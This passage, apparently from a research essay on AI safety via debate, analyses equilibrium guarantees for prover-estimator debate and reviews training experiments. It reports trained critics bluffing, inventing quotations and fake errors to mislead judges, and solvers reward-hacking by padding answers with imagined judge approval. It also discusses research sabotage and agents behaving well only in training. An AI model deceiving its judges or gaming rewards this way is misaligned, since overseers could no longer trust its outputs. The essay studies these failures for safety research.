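In one example, such a critic lets errors persist. The same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and a proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. With one argument, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever the critic replies, while with the other, the verdict depends on the critic's reply. The proposer starts with a random combination and changes it only after a loss.

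A critic can always concede or always contest the answer without knowing which answer is right. If the critic always concedes, there is a 1/4 chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument that leaves the verdict to the critic. The proposer then wins every round and never changes its answer or argument. Over 1,000 rounds, this alone produces an average of 250 wrong answers. If the critic always contests, the average number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, because the proposer soon runs out of losing combinations.

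Lechner and colleagues propose to train debaters on regret, which penalizes the critic only for losing rounds it could have won. They prove that the two debaters' combined regret is at least the number of wrong answers, so low regret for both ensures few errors. But in another of their examples, debaters who minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong in half the rounds, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

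Penalizing deviation from a reference policy could also help. If Alice always answers honestly, all of Bob's strategies earn the same, so the penalty makes him play exactly his reference policy. If that policy samples carefully, he would keep checking.

A losing critic might also become harmful if the judge makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight because only a risky move can still win. If Alice is honest, Bob can win only if the judge errs, so training would reward him for steering debates toward claims the judge tends to get wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores instead of wins and losses, so that a gamble that worsens the average result also lowers the expected reward.

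### Do learners find dominant strategies?

Learning programs do not always settle on a weakly dominant strategy. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is weakly dominant. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied two bidding programs that learn by multiplicative weights, the basic form of the algorithm that Lazarsfeld and colleagues analysed. They proved that the program with the lower value keeps spreading its bids over the whole range from zero to its true value instead of settling on that value. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.5 under truthful bidding.

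Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, explain that the bidding program with the higher value for the item quickly learns to outbid the other. The losing program then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it gets too little signal to learn to bid truthfully. However, they found that in second-price auctions it converges to truthful bidding if it learns strictly faster than the winner.

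*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that, after an initial period of exploration, learners also converge to truthful bidding when their values are drawn from a distribution. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference from the fixed-value case to whether the same bidder always wins. They restore convergence with fixed values by adding a little randomness to the auction, which makes truthful bidding strictly better than any other bid.

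Bob's position resembles that of the losing bidder, although bidders don't play a zero-sum game against each other. If Alice nearly always answers correctly, he loses whatever he does and has little to learn from. Debate designers could add randomness too, for example by making Alice defend a wrong answer in 5 percent of debates without telling Bob which ones. A useless critic would lose these debates and a perfect critic would win them, so the useless critic's exploitability would rise from 0 to 0.05. A critic who samples over 4,714 runs would have an exploitability of at most 0.0005. A developer could then use exploitability to tell the two critics apart, provided the bound was well below 0.05.

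## Prover-estimator debate: how small the gap must be for correct answers

The protocol with a dominant strategy builds on prover-estimator debate, and its four designers worked on both. The main theorem for prover-estimator debate covers approximate equilibria, so we can calculate how close to equilibrium training must get for the answers to be mostly correct. In a modestly sized example, the permitted error is about two millionths of the largest stake.

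In July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) corrected an error in the theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Its stability condition now concerns errors in the probability of each subclaim on its own, whereas the earlier version used probabilities conditional on other subclaims.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. Bob knows that x isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without finding a factor. But to say which range contains the factor, he would have to make progress on factoring x, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for numbers this large. If the rules require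 him to pick the false subclaim, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

This is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare it to a program written as one giant function, which is probably full of bugs that even its author couldn't locate.

The problem came up when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had people debate physics questions, such as one about icebergs. They found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To do this, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. They argue for it, say that it supports the answer, and repeat. They end up either defending something true or holding many false claims that they are allowed to assume.

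Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime factor example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, since honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps being right.

### Betting on the estimator's errors

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. The protocol works as follows:

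1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob then gives a joint probability distribution over which of the subclaims are true.
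3. A random draw from this distribution gives each subclaim a truth value, and a fixed rule turns these values into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns the stake times the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of this amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with a higher stake. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim and settles a final bet in the same way.

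Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The final stake is 1, and each earlier stake is smaller by a factor of ρ, the stability number from the last section. The reward for the initial answer is therefore only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Bob can now defend himself against Alice's argument about prime factors. He gives probability zero to x being prime and says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is then 90 percent likely on its own, but all ten can't be true together, so his estimates are consistent. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero.

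Alice could profit if she knew where the factor was. Irving explains in a comment on his and Brown-Cohen's summary that the theory assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model might. A prover much stronger than its estimator could hide flaws that the estimator can't account for.

### Why the stakes have to grow

The rising stakes keep Bob from profiting by denying a true answer. Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 5. Alice correctly answers yes, but Bob gives that answer a probability of only 20 percent. His error of 0.8 saves him an average of 0.8/4096 on the initial reward. Alice then bets that his estimate is too low.

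To avoid losing that bet, Bob has to underestimate some subclaims too. Stability means that if his probability for each subclaim is off by at most e, his implied probability for the claim is off by at most 4e. He therefore needs an error of at least 0.2 on some subclaim, and Alice picks the one where his error is largest. Each round divides the error he needs by four but also multiplies the stake by four.

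| Stage | Stake | Bob's error | Stake × error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 1/4096 | 0.8 | 0.0002 (Bob's gain) |
| Round 1 | 1/1024 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Round 2 | 1/256 | 0.2 | 0.0008 |
| Round 3 | 1/64 | 0.05 | 0.0008 |
| Round 4 | 1/16 | 0.0125 | 0.0008 |
| Round 5 | 1/4 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

Bob can choose when to stop lying, but by the end he loses at least 0.0008 on average, four times what he gained. If the initial reward were as large as the final stake, he could deny the true answer, gain 0.8, and lose only 0.0008 when the human exposed his last small error. So the reward for a correct answer must be tiny compared with the later stakes.

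### Stackelberg equilibrium and the two guarantees

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays a best response. The leader chooses the best strategy given how the follower will respond. In matching pennies, a leader who had to commit to heads or tails would lose every round. If she could commit to a mixed strategy, she would play heads and tails with equal probability, which is her Nash strategy.

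Alice is the leader in prover-estimator debate. In an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob's response earns within α of the best response, and Alice's strategy earns within α of her best option. Bob's good strategies depend on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

They prove two guarantees, which together make up Theorem 6.1. Both rely on payoffs that average over the random draws.

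- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can correctly answer a question and every subclaim in her argument (provability), and the argument has stability ρ. Then she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on that question, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice commits to, some Bob with limited computing power holds her average payoff over questions to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share she answers correctly, plus a small error η.

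To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who treats all combinations of truth values as equally likely. Whenever Alice's strategy can be used to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, they adjust those probabilities to reduce the difference. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible, so the resulting Bob isn't much more complicated than Alice. Nobody could carry out this construction, because every adjustment requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

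The upper bound on Bob's size, and so on the computing power he needs, grows with 1/η² and with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For nine subclaims, 2³ᵠ is about 134 million, and for the sixty papers in the earlier example it is about 10⁵⁴. A much smaller Bob might be enough, but the proof guarantees an efficient Bob only when each step has few subclaims.

### From Alice's payoff to her wrong answers

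Let R be the initial reward, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and let w be the share of questions Alice answers wrongly. Suppose provability and stability each fail on at most a share εR of questions. Theorem 6.2 follows from comparing Alice's payoff with the payoff she could have had by being honest.

By soundness, some Bob holds Alice to (1 − w)R + η. The Bob she actually faces does at most α worse, so her payoff is at most

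(1 − w)R + η + α.

An honest Alice would earn at least R wherever both conditions hold. On the remaining questions, at most a share 2εR, she might lose about 1, which brings her average down to about R − 2εR. Since the actual Alice is within α of her best option, her payoff is at least

R − 2εR − α.

The lower bound can't exceed the upper bound. Rearranging and dividing by R gives

w ≤ 2ε + η/R + 2α/R.

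If η = εR and α is less than εR, the right side is below 5ε. By the theorem, Alice therefore answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with α < ε/ρᵈ⁺¹.

For ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the initial reward R is 1/4096, so α must be below 0.01/4096, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, to guarantee more than 95 percent correct answers. The guarantee also requires that provability and stability each fail on at most one question in about 410,000.

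This last requirement is so strict because an honest Alice might lose heavily on a question where a condition fails. If she could recognize such questions, she could always say that Bob's estimates are about right and lose nothing. Each failure would then lower her payoff by at most R instead of about 1, and the theorem could still hold with failures on about 1 percent of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't consider this variation, and it would require Alice to know which of her arguments she can't defend.

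The same comparison works for the duality gap. Against the Bob from training, an honest Alice would earn at least R − 2εR, while the actual Alice's worst case is at most (1 − w)R + η. The gap is at least the difference between these, so

w ≤ 2ε + η/R + gap/R.

With the same numbers, the bound on wrong answers is 3 percent plus 4,096 times the gap.

| Duality gap | Wrong answers, at most |
|---|---|
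| 0 | 3% |
| 0.000001 | 3.4% |
| 0.000005 | 5% |
| 0.00001 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 44% |
| 0.001 | no limit |

A gap of 0.001 guarantees nothing about correctness here, although it would look excellent in most games with stakes of 1. A simple strategy shows that a better proof couldn't change this. Suppose Alice always gives the wrong answer and always says that Bob's estimates are about right. She never bets, so her worst-case payoff is 0. An honest Alice can guarantee herself 1/4096, and a Bob who knows all the answers can stop her from getting more. The always-wrong strategy therefore has an exploitability of 1/4096, or about 0.00024. When the always-wrong Alice plays against the Bob who knows all the answers, the duality gap is also 1/4096, and none of her answers are correct.

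Alice's payoff barely depends on whether her answer is correct, as with the subtle falsehood. If she can find a final claim on which Bob's estimate is off by 0.01 in a direction she can predict, she earns 0.01, about 41 times the reward for a correct answer. She would profit from a wrong answer if it led to final claims on which Bob's estimates were worse by 0.0003. A correct answer stays worthwhile for her only if Bob's errors are smaller than this wherever she can exploit them.

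### Correct answers without honest arguments

The theorem covers only Alice's initial answers. Her other statements can be false even in an exact equilibrium. For example, if Bob assigns probability 1 to a true claim, Alice can falsely say that his estimate is too high. The verdict is also 1, so the bet's payoff is zero either way. As long as she bets correctly whenever Bob is wrong, she keeps her guaranteed payoff of R.

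An Alice who always answers correctly but never bets is as exploitable as the one who always answers wrongly. Bob can deny all her answers with complete confidence, and she earns nothing. At an exploitability of 0.00024, Alice's answers could therefore be all correct or all wrong.

The guarantee also doesn't make Bob's probabilities true. In the example with prime factors, he gives each of ten subclaims a probability of 90 percent, although nine are certainly true and one is certainly false. Those estimates are a reasonable expression of uncertainty, but Bob's incentives don't always require him to be even that reasonable. If Alice never bets, his estimates for the subclaims don't affect his payoff, so he can state any numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to stop debaters from hiding information in the subclaims, a problem related to the one Holland and colleagues studied.

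The bound on wrong answers is an average over the distribution of questions, so an error rate of 5 percent could mean that Alice is wrong about everything in one subject that makes up 5 percent of the questions. Correctness is defined by the human judgements at the bottom of the argument. If people systematically favour claims that sound optimistic, the protocol inherits that bias.

How often the two conditions hold is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim, since a majority vote can then tolerate some errors. But the judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Beth Barnes objected in the comments that the original definition of stability excluded arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof where every step has to be right. The corrected definition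 allows such arguments, but the theorem then requires a much smaller α. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, so with d = 5 the initial reward falls to one millionth, and α must be below 10⁻⁸ for the same 95 percent.

### Can developers read success off the payoff?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because soundness holds without it. But soundness only limits Alice's payoff. If she has no stable argument for the right answer, honesty may not guarantee her a positive payoff, and always answering wrongly without betting could then be an optimal strategy. A developer would need a way to notice this.

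In reply, the paper proposes that developers check Alice's expected payoff. If training has succeeded, she earns about R. If the conditions fail and she often answers wrongly, a good Bob holds her payoff below a known threshold. This test is valid in principle and doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers.

In the example, however, the developer would have to distinguish an average payoff of 0.00024 from zero just to tell an Alice who is always right from one who is always wrong. If Alice bets on final claims to which Bob gives even odds, each debate adds or subtracts 0.5, and the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 17 million debates. If Bob is 99 percent sure of the final claims, and right about that often, about 660,000 debates are enough. Telling 95 percent correct answers from 100 percent takes 400 times as many debates in either case (6.7 billion or 270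 million), each ending with a human judgement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates, here 1,024, to get a useful signal. That would be right if a wrong answer caused a rare but unmistakable loss, as in the protocol by Li and colleagues, where Alice loses outright when Bob catches her. In prover-estimator debate, right and wrong answers differ in payoff by a tiny amount in every debate, and larger random gains and losses can hide this difference. The number of debates needed then grows with the square of 1/R, unless Bob's estimates are precise enough to keep the noise small.

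Measuring Alice's payoff precisely would still not be enough, because it also depends on Bob. An Alice who always answers wrongly but wins an average of 0.00024 from Bob's estimation errors has the same payoff as an honest Alice facing a perfect Bob. The test works only if Bob is within a small fraction of R of the best response, which nobody can observe directly. A developer could train stronger estimators against a fixed Alice and check whether her payoff falls. If it does, the earlier payoff was misleading. Otherwise, the developer has some evidence of success, although training may just have failed to find a better Bob.

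A payoff far above R shows that Bob is a bad estimator. A good Bob can hold any Alice to about R, so an Alice who earns 0.01 per debate must be exploiting errors that a better Bob would not make. It is therefore much easier to use the payoff to detect a bad estimator than to confirm that answers are correct.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one to eight billion parameters to play the prover and the estimator. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger language models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou used the judge's verdicts to improve the estimator's probabilities, and updated the prover a fifth as often, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

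Neither player clearly improved. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover hardly moved from its reference policy. In one sample debate with a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn. I don't think their experiment can establish this, because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts, any of which could explain the result. They also trained the estimator for calibration instead of training it to minimize the prover's reward, so the two models weren't playing the theorem's zero-sum game. In that game,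 a prover can always get at least zero by never betting. A prover that averaged below zero there would not yet have learned even this, and its play would be far too imprecise for us to learn anything about its answers from its payoff.

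## Debaters trained against a language-model judge

Guan and Hou's debaters barely learned, but in August 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got clearer results with a simpler debate game. They found that a language model solved more mathematics problems after training against a critic. However, the critic also learned to mislead the judge. Misleading the judge may be equilibrium play in the game defined by the judge's verdicts.

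### Solving problems for a fallible judge

Alice is the solver and Bob the critic. A single model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both debaters with different prompts. Each can first reason in a section that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes.

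The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, because they want debate to work where no key exists. The judge alone can solve about 67 percent of the held-out problems. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

They compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge votes on her solution without a critique. In the other, she earns a reward whenever her answer matches the key, which gives a rough upper bound on what a judge could achieve.

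| Source of Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 0.726 |
| Judge, after debate | 4 | 0.747 |
| Answer key | 1 | 0.773 |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak is the higher one, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

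The larger difference came after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. She learned to pad her solutions with imagined comments from Bob or the judge, and about 90 percent of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. In one case, she answered 128 to a counting problem whose correct answer is 704, then added that Bob couldn't find flaws and that the judge could easily follow the logic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

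Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with debate, and Alice's accuracy under debate levelled off near its peak. A developer without an answer key would value this stability more than the extra two points, because they couldn't tell when to stop training.

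These accuracies don't measure honesty. A solver that sincerely reports its best attempt can still be wrong, and Alice got 23 percent of the problems wrong even when the answer key determined her reward. A correct final answer also counts even if the argument for it is flawed.

### A critic that wins by writing more

All four debate runs limited the length of Bob's critiques, usually to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favours long texts. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They now expect critics to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

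The limits made the game more balanced but did not make Bob honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. Some of his objections identified steps Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority, but they sometimes won a vote or two.

Training led Bob to this behaviour under two different prompts. The default prompt called him an "Honest Broker", told him that his first duty was to the truth, and asked him to confirm correct solutions. The alternative asked for the strongest evidence against Alice and told him never to suggest that she was right. The reward favours objecting regardless of the prompt, because Bob earns nothing if he confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to Alice, but earns 0.125 if an objection sways one vote.

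In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and used the answer key to train Bob. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for correct classifications, so he was not simply unable to recognise correct solutions. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Either would be a problem for the conjecture that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which depends on the judge recognising a good refutation.

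### Equilibrium in the game the judge defines

Exploitability depends only on the judge's votes, so lowering it can make a debater less honest. The following game is an example with invented numbers. Each entry is Alice's share of the votes. An honest Bob confirms correct solutions and objects only to wrong ones.

| | Bob is honest | Bob always objects, briefly | Bob always objects, at length |
|---|---|---|---|
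| Alice is correct | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Alice is wrong | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Without a word limit, Bob's only Nash strategy is to object at length, Alice's is to be correct, and the value of the game is 0.10. An honest Bob has an exploitability of 0.85, the highest of the three. Training that lowers Bob's exploitability therefore makes him less honest. It also weakens Alice's incentive to be correct. A wrong answer lowers her payoff by 0.55 against an honest Bob but by only 0.05 against the equilibrium Bob, so an Alice who is always wrong has an exploitability of 0.05. If Alice won the same share of votes against long critiques whether she was right or wrong, she would have no incentive to be correct, which could explain the collapse in accuracy.

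A word limit removes the last column. Bob's Nash strategy is then to object briefly to everything, so he is still dishonest at equilibrium. But a wrong answer now lowers Alice's payoff by 0.60, so by the margin inequality, an exploitability of 0.05 limits her wrong answers to about 8 percent. The limit helps by changing the game, not by bringing the players closer to the original game's equilibrium.

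Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie. They plan to deploy only Alice's first answer, and compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In the invented game, accepting his lies is reasonable as long as wrong answers still score much worse than correct ones when Bob lies. The 150-word limit could undermine this for subtle errors, which Bob may need more words to explain.

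We can only infer that the real Bob was approaching an equilibrium when he misled the judge, because Kenton and colleagues didn't measure either player's exploitability or distance from an honest policy. Their closest test paired each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, 5 percent of the run apart. Alice improved against a fixed Bob until about 40 percent of the way through training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice until about 25 percent. The researchers saw no clear cycling. We would expect these results near an equilibrium, but also if both players had merely stopped finding improvements. The test can't bound exploitability, because an opponent from a nearby point in training is unlikely to be a best response.

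The judge's correlation with the truth doesn't provide a bound either, because it is an average over the debates that the current players produce. Ganzfried's theorem from the section on Kuhn poker would imply that equilibrium play under this judge is nearly unexploitable under a perfect one, but only if the two judges' payoffs were close for every pair of strategies. A judge can assess an early Bob's critiques accurately and still fail on long critiques that Bob hasn't yet learned to write.

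### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from Alice. The judge's correlation with the truth held up best with the rebuttal and worst without a critic, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone, while adding the rebuttal didn't help the normal judge.

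The arguments got worse. When Alice could not reply, Bob relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations from her solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. He behaved similarly when she could reply, and she responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Accuracy improved anyway, perhaps because the rebuttal helped the judge refocus on the mathematics.

### Debaters instructed to deceive

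In another set of runs, the prompt told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. At first she complied, sometimes clumsily, as when she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Late in training she ignored the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as with the normal prompt. This happened with and without a critic, although without one she later hacked the judge.

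With the weakened judge, they also instructed Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. He invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training did not stop this. The judge believed many of these false claims, but Alice's accuracy still peaked about as high as when Bob was prompted to be honest.

These outcomes fit the rewards. Training removed Alice's wrong answers because they lost her votes, but it left Bob's invented errors, which won him votes. The mostly dishonest reference policy in the three-statement game also survived, because its falsehood barely reduced its payoff. Kenton and colleagues call their experiment a relatively mild stress test because a prompt is probably easier to override than a learned deceptive habit.

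### Better answers from a worse judge

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse during training.

In the invented game, when Bob objects at length, the judge rejects 90 percent of Alice's correct solutions and 95 percent of her wrong ones, so being correct still gives her a slightly higher average reward. Alice can therefore keep learning from a judge that rejects most of her correct solutions, as long as it rejects wrong ones more often.

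Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the tasks and models. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their easier problems and judge most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other study limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Their own solver and critic had more left to learn. But their critic also took over when they removed the word limits, so the harder problems alone can't explain their better result.

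The critic also has to adapt. In preliminary runs with a fixed model in place of Bob, Alice did no better than without a critic. Training against a fixed opponent rewards Alice for exploiting that opponent's weaknesses.

### When an untrained critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested existing models without training them. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. They compared this with consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and checked how often judges who reached a correct verdict had verified the arguments themselves.

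| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Verification, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
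| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The range in the first row comes from two different judge prompts. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better at telling correct from incorrect solutions than the judge was on its own. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge also verified less after hearing from the critic and took its objections on trust instead of checking them. Since both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

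*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated June 2026) adds a mathematics task and describes the condition as a capability threshold for the judge. Their paper had found that raw judge capability did not predict which pairs improved. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles but benefited from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 percent of the programming problems and did not. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty, but a threshold would have to depend on more than the judge's ability to solve the task.

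Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing, whereas Alice's rebuttal helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and rarely invented objections, so a rebuttal had little to refute. Kenton and colleagues' critic was trained to win, and it bluffed constantly. Results with an untrained critic may therefore poorly predict how well a judge will do once the critic has learned the judge's weaknesses.

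### Human judges and AI judges

Some experiments assign each debater a side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained through self-play. As Kenton and colleagues note, those debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Assigning sides lets researchers test whether a judge can find the truth, but not whether debaters would choose to argue for it.

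*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, also assigns sides. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds over pairs of statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. The study recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at around 50 percent.

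The improvement is significant (p = 0.028), but more than half of it is the rise from below chance to 50 percent. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, 57.6 percent is not significantly better than guessing. Confidence-weighted votes among human judges reached 65.3 percent after debate.

Among AI judges without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had far less room to improve than the human judges did.

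However, a debater's incentive depends on the judge's accuracy after the debate, not on how much the debate improved it. Suppose debaters could choose their sides and always faced an opponent on the other side. With the human judges, debaters arguing for the truth would win 57.6 percent of the time and their opponents 42.4 percent, a difference of 15 points. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the difference would be 58 points, even though debate made that judge less accurate. On these questions, training against Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore reward arguing for the truth much more strongly than training against the human judges.

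This advantage may not extend to questions beyond the judge's knowledge. The study tried to simulate such questions by instructing half of the AI judges to hold a false general belief, which brought their accuracy before the debate close to 50 percent. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9 percent for GPT-4o, similar to the human result, but left Claude Sonnet 4 at 50.8 percent. None of the debaters had trained against the judges they faced, and a debater that had done so for thousands of rounds could find weaknesses as easy to exploit as the preference for long critiques.

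## A safety case that relies on approximate equilibrium

A safety case is the developers' argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that learns through debate. The sketch, which Irving co-wrote, assumes prover-estimator debate or something similar.

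The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

### The four claims

To show that the agent is safe, the developers would have to defend four claims:

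1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because the developers keep debating the agent's outputs and retraining it on the results.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, which is less demanding than honest play.

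A low upper bound on the duality gap would directly support the claim about equilibrium. Training can get stuck at a local equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its policy slightly but one of them could gain by changing it a lot. The duality gap is defined over all possible policies, so a low bound on it would rule this out.

The claim about mistakes also needs a theorem that converts the gap into an error rate. In the earlier example, the theorem for prover-estimator debate holds only for departures from equilibrium of up to about two millionths. It also takes human judgement as the standard of truth. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judges to average out over training, but systematic errors would not. They suggest running trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, although judges who do well on those may still be biased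 on other questions. Measuring exploitability can't reveal such a bias, because the judges' verdicts determine the payoffs.

A bound from training is not enough for deployment, because the questions may change, or the agent may behave well only while it believes it is in training. Developers would need to show that retraining happens often enough to correct either problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases more generally for relying on tests of a finished model instead of evidence from its whole development.

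The last claim is about the datacentre and how much harm an agent could do from inside it. Exploitability has no bearing on that.

### Exact exploitability in five games

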